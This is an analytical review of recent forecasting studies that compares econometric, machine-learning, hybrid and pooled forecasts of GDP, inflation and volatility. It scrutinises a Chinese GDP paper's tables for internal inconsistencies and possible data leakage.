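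Nonlinearity had the largest effect, improving forecasts of all five variables, especially at long horizons. Penalties did no better than factors, and the alternative loss made forecasts worse on both squared and absolute error. The best tuning methods were a standard information criterion and K-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into blocks and predicts each block from the rest. Adding many predictors also helped, especially at longer horizons.

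The gains from nonlinearity were largest when economic uncertainty was high, when financial conditions were tight and when housing bubbles burst. They were also larger for models with many predictors.

These results compare the accuracy of individual models, but the accuracy of a pool also depends on how its members' errors are correlated. Still, the results suggest which models are worth pooling. A lasso or ridge regression is another linear summary of the same data and is no more accurate than the factor model, so it probably adds little to a pool that already includes a factor model. A nonlinear model is a more promising addition because its errors should differ more from the factor model's.

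The timing of the gains is a problem for equal weights, however. If the linear and nonlinear models are equally accurate in normal times and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has an RMSE 5% below either model's. If the linear model's RMSE rises to 1.5 times the nonlinear model's in a crisis and the correlation stays the same, the average has an RMSE 19% higher than the nonlinear model's.

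### Factor models joined to machine learning

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend reducing the predictors to factors and then applying a nonlinear method, which is a hybrid approach. The US GDP example from the beginning supports this: the forest on factors had an RMSE 16% below that of the linear model with factors and 9% below that of the forest on the raw series.

The review *Predictive economics* (2025) makes the broader claim that factor models often benefit from regularisation or from being part of an ensemble. The feature-by-feature experiment supports adding nonlinearity more strongly than it supports replacing the factors with penalties.

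The number and quality of the predictors also matter. Chu and Qureshi (2021), in *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods...*, forecast US GDP growth one to four quarters ahead with three sets of predictors. The first had 224 series from FRED-QD. The second had nine of these that moved closely with GDP. The third added a business conditions index that draws on weekly and monthly data. They measured errors over more than 145 overlapping subperiods, and the methods that did well were:

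| Predictors | One quarter ahead | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 224 series | No clear winner between the lasso and tree-based methods | Tree-based methods |
| Nine strong series | Lasso | Random forest or supervised factors |
| Nine series and the index | Lasso or supervised factors | Mixed-frequency regression |

With nine predictors, the lasso kept all of them and was the same as ordinary least squares. Supervised factors are computed after the predictors are screened for their relationship with growth. A mixed-frequency regression uses monthly data directly in a quarterly equation.

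The trees stood out only with many predictors and a long horizon, and even then a small regression with one timely indicator could beat them. A combination of a forest and a plain autoregression may therefore look good only because it leaves out a better econometric model. However, choosing nine series for their close relationship with GDP may have used information from the test period.

### A pool of nowcasts for Singapore

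In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) pooled nowcasts of Singapore's GDP growth, which estimate growth in the current quarter before the official figure comes out. Attolico fitted nine models to about 70 predictors, using data starting in 1990, and scored them on the 26 quarters from early 2017 to mid-2023.

A model confidence set at the 10% level then removed the random forest, the boosted trees and a standard neural network. Of the six models that remained, three were penalised regressions. Two used factors: principal component regression, which is close to an ordinary factor model, and partial least squares, which builds factors based on their relationship with growth. The last was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network similar to an LSTM. The table gives their mean squared errors.

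| | All 26 quarters | The four quarters of 2020 | Other 22 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4.97 | 26.04 | 1.14 |
| Ridge | 2.09 | 3.52 | 1.83 |
| Elastic net | 1.67 | 3.58 | 1.32 |
| Principal component regression | 2.15 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Partial least squares | 2.15 | 5.27 | 1.58 |
| GRU | 5.41 | 29.71 | 0.99 |
| Equal-weight pool | 1.67 | 3.85 | 1.27 |

The pool's mean squared error was 46% below the average member's but practically the same as the elastic net's. (Attolico lists an RMSE of 1.009 for the elastic net, which would make it much more accurate than the pool, but the elastic net's mean squared error implies an RMSE of 1.292.) Outside 2020, the GRU and the lasso were both more accurate than the pool.

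The pool's advantage was avoiding the worst choice. Before 2020, the lasso had the lowest error of the six, but a forecaster who relied on it in 2020 would have had a mean squared error of 26 that year, compared with less than 4 for the pool.

Attolico used hindsight to choose the pool's members, computing the model confidence set from errors in the same 26 quarters. The three models removed had mean squared errors between 6.7 and 8.0, so leaving them out probably made the pool look more accurate than it would have been in practice. Identifying the elastic net as the best member also required hindsight.

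Attolico reports better results for two pools with estimated weights. One weights each model by the inverse of its past RMSE and has a mean squared error of 1.43. The other reduces weights exponentially as losses build up and has one of 1.04, which is 38% below the elastic net's. But both seem to use each quarter's outcome to set the weights for that same quarter:

- The formula for the first pool's weights includes the current error.
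- In the first quarter, when there were no past errors to learn from, that pool already gave the lasso a weight of 0.262 and ridge regression 0.105.
- In the second quarter of 2020, the exponential weights on the lasso and the GRU fell to zero, just as both models failed. One quarter earlier, the two had 83% of the weight.

A forecaster could not have made that switch in time. Only the equal-weight result is usable evidence about pooling, and it is a tie.

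### Reservoir networks and adaptive weights

Ballarin and colleagues combined reservoir networks, updating the combination weights using only past errors. Most of a reservoir network's internal weights are drawn at random and left fixed, so only the final linear layer needs estimating. The errors below are again mean squared errors for US GDP growth, relative to a constant forecast.

The best single network scored 0.682 (lower is better), compared with 0.758 for an autoregression and 0.841 and 1.118 for two dynamic factor models. Only four of the 16 equal-weight pools beat the autoregression, and the best pool, at 0.730, was still less accurate than the best single network.

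Methods that learned from past errors did much better. "Follow the leader" gives all the weight to the network with the lowest total loss so far. Hedge methods spread the weight more smoothly:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(-\eta L_k)}{\sum_j\exp(-\eta L_j)}$$

where $L_k$ is network $k$'s total past loss and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights respond to it. An adaptive version chooses $\eta$ automatically. Follow the leader beat the best single network in 13 of the 16 groups and adaptive Hedge did so in 15. The lowest score was 0.465, which corresponds to an RMSE 22% below the autoregression's.

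A more varied group helped these methods but hurt the simple average. For one type of network, the researchers first varied only the random draws. When they also varied two settings across a grid, the simple average's score rose from 0.730 to 0.832 (lower is better), while follow the leader's fell from 0.587 to 0.465. One would expect this if the wider group contained more bad networks but also a few better ones.

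Follow the leader normally uses one network at a time, so its success is evidence for choosing well among many models more than for averaging them. The theory offers little reassurance in a sample this short. For losses between 0 and 1 that are independent over time, Ballarin and colleagues show that its expected total loss exceeds the best network's by at most

$$2+\frac{2\log K+4}{\Delta^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $\Delta$ is the gap in expected loss between the best and the second best. With 1,000 networks and a gap of 0.1, this limit is about 1,784, but the total loss over 48 quarters cannot exceed 48.

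The 2008–09 recession also fell in the first two years of the test, when the method could use at most seven past errors. The result could therefore be partly due to luck, although limiting the influence of extreme losses gave similar results. Since every member of the combination is a network, the study doesn't test whether adding the autoregression would have helped.

### UK inflation before and after 2020

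The most direct test of a mixed pool comes from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*. They forecast monthly UK inflation one to 24 months ahead with a seasonal ARIMA model and two boosted-tree models, one using macroeconomic series and the other using statistics on the individual prices behind the official index, such as the share that did not change. At each date, they chose the models' settings from errors in the latest 48 months for which inflation was known, which avoids tuning on the test period.

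The pool's weights also respond to past errors. After each month, the update for model $k$ is

$$v_t^k\propto\left(0.98\,v_{t-1}^k+\frac{0.02}{3}\right)\exp\left(-0.5\,|e_t^k|\right)$$

The exponential term lowers the weight of a model with large errors, and the 2% shared equally keeps each model's weight high enough to recover. For a forecast $h$ months ahead, the method applies the sharing step another $h$ times, because the outcome of the latest forecast won't be known for $h$ months. At 24 months, this keeps each model's weight between 13% and 74%.

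The table compares each forecast's MAE with that of the ARIMA model.

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees on individual prices | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 23 horizons, by up to about 40% |
| Trees on macroeconomic series | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 19 horizons, by up to 41.9% |
| Pool of all three | About equal on average, at most 9% worse | Better at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average |

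Before 2020, the pool was only slightly less accurate than the ARIMA model. After 2020, it was more accurate than ARIMA at every horizon, but not always more accurate than its best member. The macroeconomic trees cut the error by 41.9% at 23 months, while the pool cut it by about 30% at the longest horizons.

Chen and colleagues also ran the pool without the individual-price model, leaving one econometric and one machine-learning member. Adding the individual-price model after 2020 lowered the error by 2.9% on average, so the two-member pool must have been roughly 13% more accurate than the ARIMA model. The macroeconomic trees alone were 10.5% more accurate than ARIMA on average. Comparing average percentages is imprecise, but it suggests that the two-member pool was slightly more accurate than either of its members.

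Neither the ARIMA model nor the tree-based individual-price model predicted the rise in inflation in 2021–22. The gain from combining them came afterwards, when the ARIMA model predicted that inflation would stay high and the individual-price model predicted a gradual fall. All 24 horizons cover the same rise and fall, so they amount to far fewer than 24 separate successes.

The researchers let a model into the pool only if a test showed that it outperformed the existing members over the whole period or during some part of it. They ran these tests on data from 2007 to 2024, which includes the months they used for scoring. The individual-price model passed narrowly. It beat the ARIMA model only on the test for part of the period (p = 0.041) and the macroeconomic trees only on the test for the whole period (p = 0.026). A model that can pass in either of two ways has more than a 5% chance of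 getting in by luck. The damage is limited here because all three candidates got in, so the pool is the same as if they had been included from the start.

### When a single model is enough

Other recent inflation studies favour individual models. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data* (2025) forecast Indonesian inflation with several machine-learning models. Boosted trees had the lowest RMSE and MAE, with errors 53% below those of the time-series benchmark. The test covered only the 16 months from September 2020 to December 2021. Because the trees used payments data, the gain may come from the data as much as from the method.

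*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) found that simple models, especially a no-change forecast, did surprisingly well for the United States and the euro area. A type of random forest improved at longer horizons, which the study attributes to its use of longer lags of inflation.

Whether a pool could have beaten the better model in cases like these depends partly on how weak the other model is. For several pairs, the table uses the earlier condition for equal weights to show the error correlation below which the average would beat the better forecast. The limits for the two UK pairs are approximate because those pairs use the MAE.

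| Better forecast | Weaker forecast | Ratio of errors | Correlation must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP: best single reservoir network | Autoregression | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| UK inflation after 2020: trees on macroeconomic series, average horizon | Seasonal ARIMA | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Singapore GDP, 2021 to mid-2023: elastic net | Autoregression | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| UK inflation after 2020: trees on individual prices, best horizon | Seasonal ARIMA | 1.67 | 0.07 |
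| Indonesian inflation: boosted trees | Time-series benchmark | 2.14 | −0.37 |
| Singapore GDP, all 26 quarters: elastic net | Autoregression | 2.72 | −0.81 |

Two forecasts of the same variable rarely have strongly negatively correlated errors, so an equal-weight pool was very unlikely to be more accurate than both of its parts in the last two cases, though it had a good chance in the first two. The Singapore rows also show how much the result can depend on the period, because the autoregression was far less accurate in 2020 than in the following years.

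The large gaps in Singapore may partly reflect weak benchmarks. Attolico's dynamic factor model had an RMSE 2.7 times that of principal component regression, although both summarise the data with factors. This suggests a problem with that particular model, and a better econometric model might have been worth pooling.

Estimated weights would not have made the autoregression much more useful over the 26 quarters. If its errors had a correlation of 0.3 with those of the elastic net, the optimal weight on the autoregression would be about 3%, and including it would lower the RMSE by less than 0.3%. A forecaster would probably gain more by replacing it with a small regression on a timely indicator such as industrial production, which was the most important predictor in both of Attolico's neural networks.

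## A Chinese GDP study examined table by table

*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 ways of predicting China's quarterly GDP growth, an unusually wide range for one study. They include econometric models, machine-learning models, hybrids and pools. The tables are detailed enough to check against each other, and some of the figures are inconsistent.

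*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, by Yang and colleagues, dates from July 2024 and uses no method more advanced than boosted trees, so it provides no evidence about current pretrained time-series models. In December 2025 the research index EconPapers gave no later date for the paper and did not link to a journal version. ShanghaiTech University still listed it as a working paper in July 2026.

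### The models and pools

| Group | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Econometric | 2 | An autoregression and a factor model |
| Machine-learning | 7 | Two random forests and five boosting models |
| Hybrid ("combined") | 10 | The same seven methods with factors as inputs, plus two kernel ridge regressions and a lasso |
| Equal-weight and median pools ("mixed") | 6 | The mean and median forecasts of the machine-learning models, of the hybrids, and of both |
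| Weighted pools | 15 | Weighted averages of the 17 machine-learning models and hybrids |

None of the pools includes a purely econometric model. Econometrics enters only through the factors in the hybrid models, so the study can show whether factors are good inputs for machine learning, but not whether averaging an autoregression with a random forest improves accuracy.

The forecasts are nowcasts of each quarter's growth from a year earlier. The models use about 20 series, such as industrial output, retail sales and imports, including their values for the quarter being forecast. The training data expand over time but start afresh in 1996, 2000 and 2005 as more series become available. The models for the first quarter of 2010 therefore had only 20 quarters to learn from.

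In the weighted pools, model $j$'s weight depends on $S_j$, the sum of its losses over the previous four, six or eight quarters. Yang and colleagues made the weights proportional either to $1/S_j$ or, as in the Hedge method, to $\exp(-\beta S_j)$, with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. If two models have total losses of 0.8 and 1.6, the first formula gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and the second gives 0.60 and 0.40 when $\beta$ is 0.5. If both losses are ten times smaller, the first formula gives the same weights, but the second gives 0.51 and 0.49. The exponential weights are therefore close to equal in calm periods, when losses are small. Both formulas use only earlier quarters, so a forecaster could have applied them at the time, unlike Attolico's weighted pools for Singapore.

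### The hybrids from 2005 to 2015

The first main comparison covers the 42 quarters from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2015.

| | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning models, mean forecast | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Machine-learning models, median forecast | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Hybrids, mean forecast | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Hybrids, median forecast | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Both groups, mean forecast | 0.65 | 0.46 |
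| Autoregression | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| Factor model | 1.19 | 0.82 |

The hybrids' mean forecast had an RMSE 36% below that of one component, the factor model, but 33% above that of the other, the machine-learning models. Adding the hybrids to the machine-learning pool raised its RMSE by 13%. The 15 weighted pools had RMSEs between 0.61 and 0.65, and none was as accurate as the simple average of the seven machine-learning models.

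That average was slightly more accurate than its best member, a random forest with an RMSE of 0.58, and the median forecast was 11% more accurate. Pooling therefore met the higher standard, but all the pooled forecasts came from machine-learning models.

The two econometric models are weak benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also quote results for the same quarters from a 2021 study by Liang and co-authors, in which a simple ARIMA model had an RMSE of 0.87 and a mixed-frequency regression had 0.81. The hybrids' advantage over the mixed-frequency regression is only 6%. The comparison is rough, because Liang's models may have had less data on the quarter they were forecasting.

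The model labelled "AR" may not be an autoregression. Yang and colleagues report Shapley values, which measure how much each predictor moves a model's forecasts. For this model, the values are large for industrial output, retail sales and surveys of purchasing managers, which an autoregression does not use. If the model was instead a linear regression on some 20 predictors, estimated on as few as 20 quarters, its poor record is unsurprising.

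The Shapley values also suggest why the hybrids were less accurate than the machine-learning models: factors can dilute a single series that tracks GDP closely. Industrial output was the most important predictor for nearly all the models that used the raw series, with values from 0.51 to 1.05. In the hybrids its value was at most 0.06, and property construction and imports mattered much more.

### The order reverses after 2014

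For later years, Yang and colleagues compared their pools with a survey of chief economists by the Yicai Research Institute. The survey had only 30 usable quarters between 2014 and 2023, because most fourth quarters were missing.

| | RMSE, 2014–2023 | MAE, 2014–2023 | RMSE, 2014–2019 | RMSE, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning models, mean forecast | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 2.16 |
| Machine-learning models, median forecast | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 2.35 |
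| Hybrids, mean forecast | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| Hybrids, median forecast | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1.53 |
| Experts, mean forecast | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Experts, median forecast | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

The hybrids were now more accurate than the machine-learning models, and the experts were far more accurate than both. The accuracy tables omit the econometric models for these years. Yang and colleagues plot the other models against the autoregression for 2010 to 2023 and report that all types improved on it, but a reader can't compare the hybrids with the factor model, the econometric component of the hybrids.

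The nine pandemic quarters from 2020 to 2022 largely determine the RMSEs for the whole period, accounting for about 98% of the total squared error of the hybrids' median forecast. Growth was −6.9% in the first quarter of 2020 and, according to *China macroeconomic report 2021* (Liu, Liu and Yan, 2021), 18.3% a year later. The hybrids were also more accurate in the 18 quarters before the pandemic, but only by about 0.06 percentage points. The GDP study gives no result for a no-change forecast, which might have done about as well in such a stable period.

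The hybrids' RMSE is 10% lower than the machine-learning models' when forecasts are pooled by mean and 31% lower when they are pooled by median. Using the median instead of the mean raises the machine-learning models' RMSE from 1.17 to 1.23 but lowers their MAE from 0.68 to 0.55. A likely reason, as with Ballarin and colleagues' networks, is that only a few models predicted the extreme quarters well, while the median was closer in ordinary quarters.

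### The same methods with and without factors

Unlike the machine-learning group, the hybrid group uses factors in its models, and it also has three extra members, the kernel ridge regressions and the lasso. Comparing each of the seven shared methods with and without factors removes the difference in membership. The table is calculated from the RMSEs of the individual models.

| | Average RMSE without factors | Average RMSE with factors | Methods that did better with factors |
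|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 5 of 7 |
| 2000–2003 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0 of 7 |
| 2004–2009 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1 of 7 |
| 2014–2019 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 3 of 7, with one tie |
| 2020–2022 | 2.66 | 2.92 | 2 of 7 |
| 2023 | 1.65 | 0.66 | 6 of 7 |

From 2020 to 2022, five of the seven methods did worse with factors. The hybrid group's lead in those years therefore seems to come from its three extra members, which had the lowest RMSEs of all 17 models. If Yang and colleagues had put a kernel ridge regression and a lasso on the raw series into the machine-learning group, the order might not have reversed.

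Factors clearly helped in the late 1990s and in 2023, though 2023 is only four quarters. They hurt in most years between 2000 and 2009. These averages are for individual models, not pools, but they give little reason to think that factors reliably improve a forest or boosted trees on these data.

### From worst hybrid to best

From 2008 to 2010, the two kernel ridge hybrids had RMSEs of 1.61 and 1.62, while the other three hybrids listed had RMSEs between 0.77 and 0.96. From 2020 to 2022, both kernel ridge hybrids had an RMSE of 0.92, the lowest of all the individual models. The next best was the lasso hybrid at 1.68.

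Yang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the shock. The pandemic took growth far outside the range of the training data, and kernel ridge regression can predict values outside that range, while tree models can't. They also write that the kernel ridge hybrids did better than other models from 2014 to 2019, but in their own figures, seven of the other 15 models had a lower RMSE than either hybrid.

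The two hybrids use different nonlinear transformations, a polynomial and a Gaussian one, yet their RMSEs never differ by more than 0.02 in any period. They probably both ended up close to a straight-line regression on the factors. The record of the ordinary factor model supports this reading, since its RMSE was close to theirs whenever the tables include it:

| | 1996–1999 | 2000–2003 | 2004–2009 | 2008–2010 | 2005–2015 |
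|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge hybrid (polynomial) | 0.77 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Factor model | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 1.19 |

The factor model may therefore have done about as well as the best hybrids in the pandemic, so its absence from the later tables is a serious gap. *Parameter Proliferation in Nowcasting* (Cashin, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. It tested models on China's GDP growth from early 2020 to early 2023, starting from 166 variables. A lasso was the most accurate, but only when economic judgement guided the choice of variables. A bridge equation, which is an ordinary regression of GDP on a few monthly indicators converted to quarterly data, was nearly as accurate. The comparison did not include forests or boosted trees.

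A forecaster at the end of 2019 would have had no good reason to pick the kernel ridge hybrids, given their results in the previous crisis. Weighting the models by their recent errors captured part of the benefit. Over 2014 to 2023, the best weighted pool, which used inverse losses over four quarters, had an RMSE of 0.82, compared with 1.01 for the equal-weight mean of the same 17 models. But the median of the 17 forecasts, which needs no weights, had an RMSE of 0.86.

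### An impossible error in 2023

In the comparison with the experts for 2023, the machine-learning models' mean forecast has an MAE of 3.51 and an RMSE of 3.59, while the hybrids' mean forecast has an MAE of 0.11. The MAE of 3.51 cannot be right, so it is not evidence that the machine-learning models did badly that year.

The seven models in that pool have MAEs between 0.66 and 2.03 for 2023. Their average is 1.19, which the mean forecast's MAE can't exceed. The comparison with the experts leaves out the fourth quarter of 2023, but that can't explain the gap between the two tables. Dropping one quarter of four raises an MAE by at most a third, and only by that much if the error in that quarter was zero. Over the remaining three quarters, the models' average MAE was therefore at most 1.59, and the worst model's was at most 2.71.

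The median forecast's MAE of 3.71 is also impossible. With seven members, the median's MAE can be at most 1.75 times the members' average MAE, which puts the limit here at 2.79.

The RMSE conflicts with the rest of its own row as well. The squared RMSE for the whole period should be the average of the squared RMSEs for the three subperiods, weighted by their 18, nine and three quarters:

$$\sqrt{0.6\times0.22^2+0.3\times2.16^2+0.1\times3.59^2}=1.65$$

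The table gives 1.17. The same calculation reproduces the full-period RMSE of both hybrid pools.

The other rows allow an estimate of the correct value. The mean forecast of all 17 models is seven parts machine learning and ten parts hybrid. It had an MAE of 0.37 in 2023 and the hybrids' mean forecast had 0.11, so the machine-learning MAE must lie between

$$\frac{17\times0.37-10\times0.11}{7}=0.74\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{17\times0.37+10\times0.11}{7}=1.06$$

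The hybrids were still much more accurate in those three quarters, with an MAE 85 to 90% lower. The table implies 97% because the slip makes the machine-learning error look three to five times as large as it was.

This slip does not affect the full-period comparison, because the RMSE would be higher than 1.17 if it included an error of 3.59. But the full-period figures have a smaller inconsistency. The pandemic quarters alone imply an RMSE of at least 1.18 for the machine-learning mean and 1.28 for the median, above the reported 1.17 and 1.23. If the subperiod figures for 2014 to 2022 are correct, the mean's full-period RMSE was about 1.22 to 1.25, and the hybrids' lead was around 15% instead of 10%.

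The results for 1996 to 1999 contain a similar mistake. An MAE can never be larger than the RMSE for the same forecasts, but it is for 16 of the 19 individual models. One hybrid has an RMSE of 0.38 and an MAE of 0.96. These "MAEs" tend to be highest for the models with the lowest RMSEs, so they may be correlations entered in the wrong column. The weighted pools have MAEs of about 2.8, 4.0 and 5.1 for windows of four, six and eight quarters. The first few quarters have no past errors to set the weights, and scoring them as forecasts of zero growth would produce MAEs of about this size.

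### Forests that predicted the unprecedented

Another problem affects more of the results. A random forest can't forecast growth below the lowest rate in its training data. For the first quarter of 2020, those data began in 2005, and the lowest growth rate in them was the 5.8% of the previous quarter. Actual growth was −6.9%, so any forest trained in this way must have missed by at least 12.7 points. Even with perfect forecasts in the other 11 quarters from 2020 to 2022, its RMSE would be at least

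$$\frac{12.7}{\sqrt{12}}=3.67$$

The study's four forests have RMSEs of 1.96, 2.28, 2.86 and 3.38 for those years, all below the minimum.

Yang and colleagues may have trained the forests on something other than the growth rate, such as its change from the previous quarter, without saying so. Alternatively, the training data may have included the outcome the forest was supposed to predict. Such leakage would probably not be limited to the pandemic. Forests and boosted trees can fit their training data very closely, so it would make them look better in every period, especially against linear models and human forecasters. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

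The choice of predictors is another possible source of leakage. Yang and colleagues tried the money supply, share prices, interbank interest rates, car sales and industrial profits, but left them out because of their sample periods or forecast performance. If they judged performance on the test quarters, the reported errors are too low.

Some inputs may also have been published too late for a real forecaster to use. The models use GDP growth in the United States, Japan, the euro area and South Korea, and the method as described includes the current quarter's figures. China publishes its GDP sooner than many other countries, as Cashin and colleagues note. South Korean growth was among the five most important predictors for the models using the raw series, so the timing could affect the results.

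### Do the experts' forecasts contain everything in the models'?

The experts' lower error does not by itself make the models useless, because a less accurate forecast can still improve a pool. To examine this, Yang and colleagues ran an encompassing test. It regresses the experts' error $e^E_t$ on the difference between that error and a model pool's error $e^P_t$:

$$e^E_t=(1-\lambda)\,(e^E_t-e^P_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

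The coefficient $1-\lambda$ estimates the best weight for the model pool when averaging it with the experts' forecasts. If it is zero, including the pool does not improve accuracy.

In the study's 12 versions of the test, the estimated weights on the models ranged from −0.08 to 0.16. Only the largest was significant, and it came from combining the experts' mean forecast with the median forecast of all 17 models. The figures labelled as t-statistics must be standard errors, because a t-statistic of 0.06 could not make that result significant. One significant result in 12 tests could easily be luck. Even if the result is taken at face value, a 16% weight on the models, chosen with hindsight, would have lowered the mean squared error of the experts' mean forecast by about 19%, while using the experts' median instead of their mean would have lowered it by 16% without any model.

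Yang and colleagues conclude that the experts' forecasts already contain the information in the models' forecasts. That is reasonable for the pandemic, which accounts for nearly all the squared error in the regression, but it may be wrong for ordinary years. From 2014 to 2019, the hybrids' median forecast had an RMSE of 0.13 and the experts' median had 0.17. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the most accurate combination would have given the hybrids about 75% of the weight. A test on the 18 quarters before the pandemic would have been more informative about normal times than the pooled result.

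### Which conclusions survive

The experts' advantage during the pandemic is the most secure result. Leakage, late data and the selection of predictors would all have helped the models, but the experts' RMSE was less than a third of the hybrids'. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the experts' use of real-time information and their understanding of the shock. The paper doesn't give the survey dates, so the experts may also have forecast late enough in each quarter to know a good deal about it.

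The machine-learning models' lead over the econometric models from 2005 to 2015 is large, but it depends on two poor benchmarks and on tree-based methods whose 2020 results are unexplained. The comparison would have to be rerun with a proper autoregression and a documented training procedure before anyone could rely on the size of the lead. The ranking of hybrids and machine-learning models changes with the period and with which models are included in each group, so the study does not show that either group is more accurate in general.

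It also leaves open whether averaging machine-learning and econometric forecasts would have worked. For 2005 to 2015, we can calculate how low the correlation between two forecasts' errors had to be for their equal-weight average to beat the better one, here the machine-learning models' mean forecast. If the other forecast was the study's own autoregression, the correlation had to be below −0.25, which is very unlikely. The limit rises to 0.34 with Liang's mixed-frequency regression, and to 0.74 with the mean of a different expert survey, run from Peking University, which had an RMSE of 0.65 over those years.

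## Averaging pretrained time-series models with econometric ones

The Chinese GDP study included no purely econometric model in its pools and used no method newer than boosted trees. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, averaged the forecasts of a pretrained time-series model and a standard econometric one, then compared the average with each model alone. The data are financial rather than macroeconomic, but forecasts can be tested every trading day, so the test period is far more informative than any for GDP.

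### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

Developers train these models on huge collections of series, such as electricity use, web traffic, shop sales and weather. They give the network the first part of a series, compare its forecast with what came next, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. After doing this for a very large number of series, they fix the weights $\theta$. To forecast a new series, the user supplies only its recent values:

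$$(\hat y_{T+1},\dots,\hat y_{T+H})=f_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T)$$

Most models split these values into short runs, turn each run into a list of numbers that the network can process, and convert the network's output into a forecast. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting because the user estimates nothing from the new series.

An autoregression estimates its coefficients from the series being forecast, and in a short sample those estimates are noisy. A pretrained model avoids that noise and isn't limited to a few chosen lags, but it may apply patterns learned from web traffic that don't hold for inflation. Because the two kinds of model have partly different sources of error, averaging their forecasts can cancel some of it.

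### The volatility benchmark and its score

Brini used data up to January 2026 to forecast volatility one, five and 22 trading days ahead for 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The target was realised volatility, the square root of realised variance, which is the sum of a day's squared five-minute returns. The test period included 1,764 one-day-ahead forecasts for each stock.

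The main benchmark was Log-HAR, a version of the heterogeneous autoregression that works with logarithms:

$$\text{forecast of }\log v_{t+1}=a+b\,\log v_t+c\,\log v_t^{\text{week}}+d\,\log v_t^{\text{month}}$$

Here $v_t$ is the latest day's volatility and the other two terms use its averages over the last 5 and 22 days. The slow-moving monthly average lets four coefficients capture the long memory of volatility. Brini re-estimated Log-HAR and seven other econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days. The pretrained models received the same 1,000 days as input, except for Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), which accepts at most 512.

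The main score was the QLIKE loss. For a variance forecast $F$ and realised variance $V$, it is

$$L(F,V)=\frac{V}{F}-\log\frac{V}{F}-1$$

QLIKE is zero when the forecast is exactly right, and it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If realised variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 1.5 has a loss of 0.07. QLIKE is also less sensitive than squared error to extreme days. Brini divided each model's QLIKE by Log-HAR's for each asset, then averaged these ratios over the 50 assets.

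### Nine pretrained models against Log-HAR

| Pretrained model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai-MoE | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
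| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only TTM beat Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1.6% at one day and slightly less at longer ones. It is also the smallest of the nine models, with 855,100 weights compared with 200 million for TimesFM 2.5. Brini estimates that TTM's advantage at the one-day horizon is worth about two basis points (0.02% of wealth) a year, before trading costs, to an investor aiming for constant volatility.

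Several rankings change under squared error. TimesFM 2.5 and both versions of Chronos-Bolt had a lower average squared error than Log-HAR at all three horizons, and TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest of all 17 models at the one-day horizon. These models did worse on QLIKE because their forecasts were too low. At the one-day horizon, realised variance was on average 1.22 times the forecast of the larger Chronos-Bolt model, 1.13 times Log-HAR's and 1.05 times TTM's.

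TTM's lead at the two shorter horizons comes mostly from this difference in level. Brini also multiplied every model's variance forecast by the average ratio of realised to forecast variance over its last 250 forecasts. After this correction, TTM was 1.6% worse than Log-HAR at one and five days and remained better only at 22 days.

Pretraining still seems to have helped. Brini fitted boosted trees and two neural networks to each asset's own history, and all three were less accurate than Log-HAR at every horizon. At the one-day horizon, their losses were 5% to 17% higher. TTM is also a small neural network, so its better results probably come from the many other series in its training data. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, because none of the nine models did significantly worse on dates after its weights were final. For some models, though, that period was short.

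### Does the average beat the better model?

The abstract of Brini's paper says that the equal-weight average of TTM and Log-HAR matches the best single model, but the section on combinations is meant to explain why the average beats both models. The detailed results support both claims, though in different senses.

| | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, loss relative to Log-HAR | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
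| Equal-weight average | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Average with estimated weights | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Assets where the equal-weight average beat both models | 32 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Assets where it stayed in the model confidence set | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Across all assets, the equal-weight average of TTM and Log-HAR beat both models at every horizon, but its loss was only 0.3 to 0.6% below TTM's. One day was the only horizon at which it beat the better model on most individual assets. At that horizon, it was significantly more accurate than Log-HAR on 35 assets, but it was significantly more accurate than TTM on at most 12 assets at any horizon.

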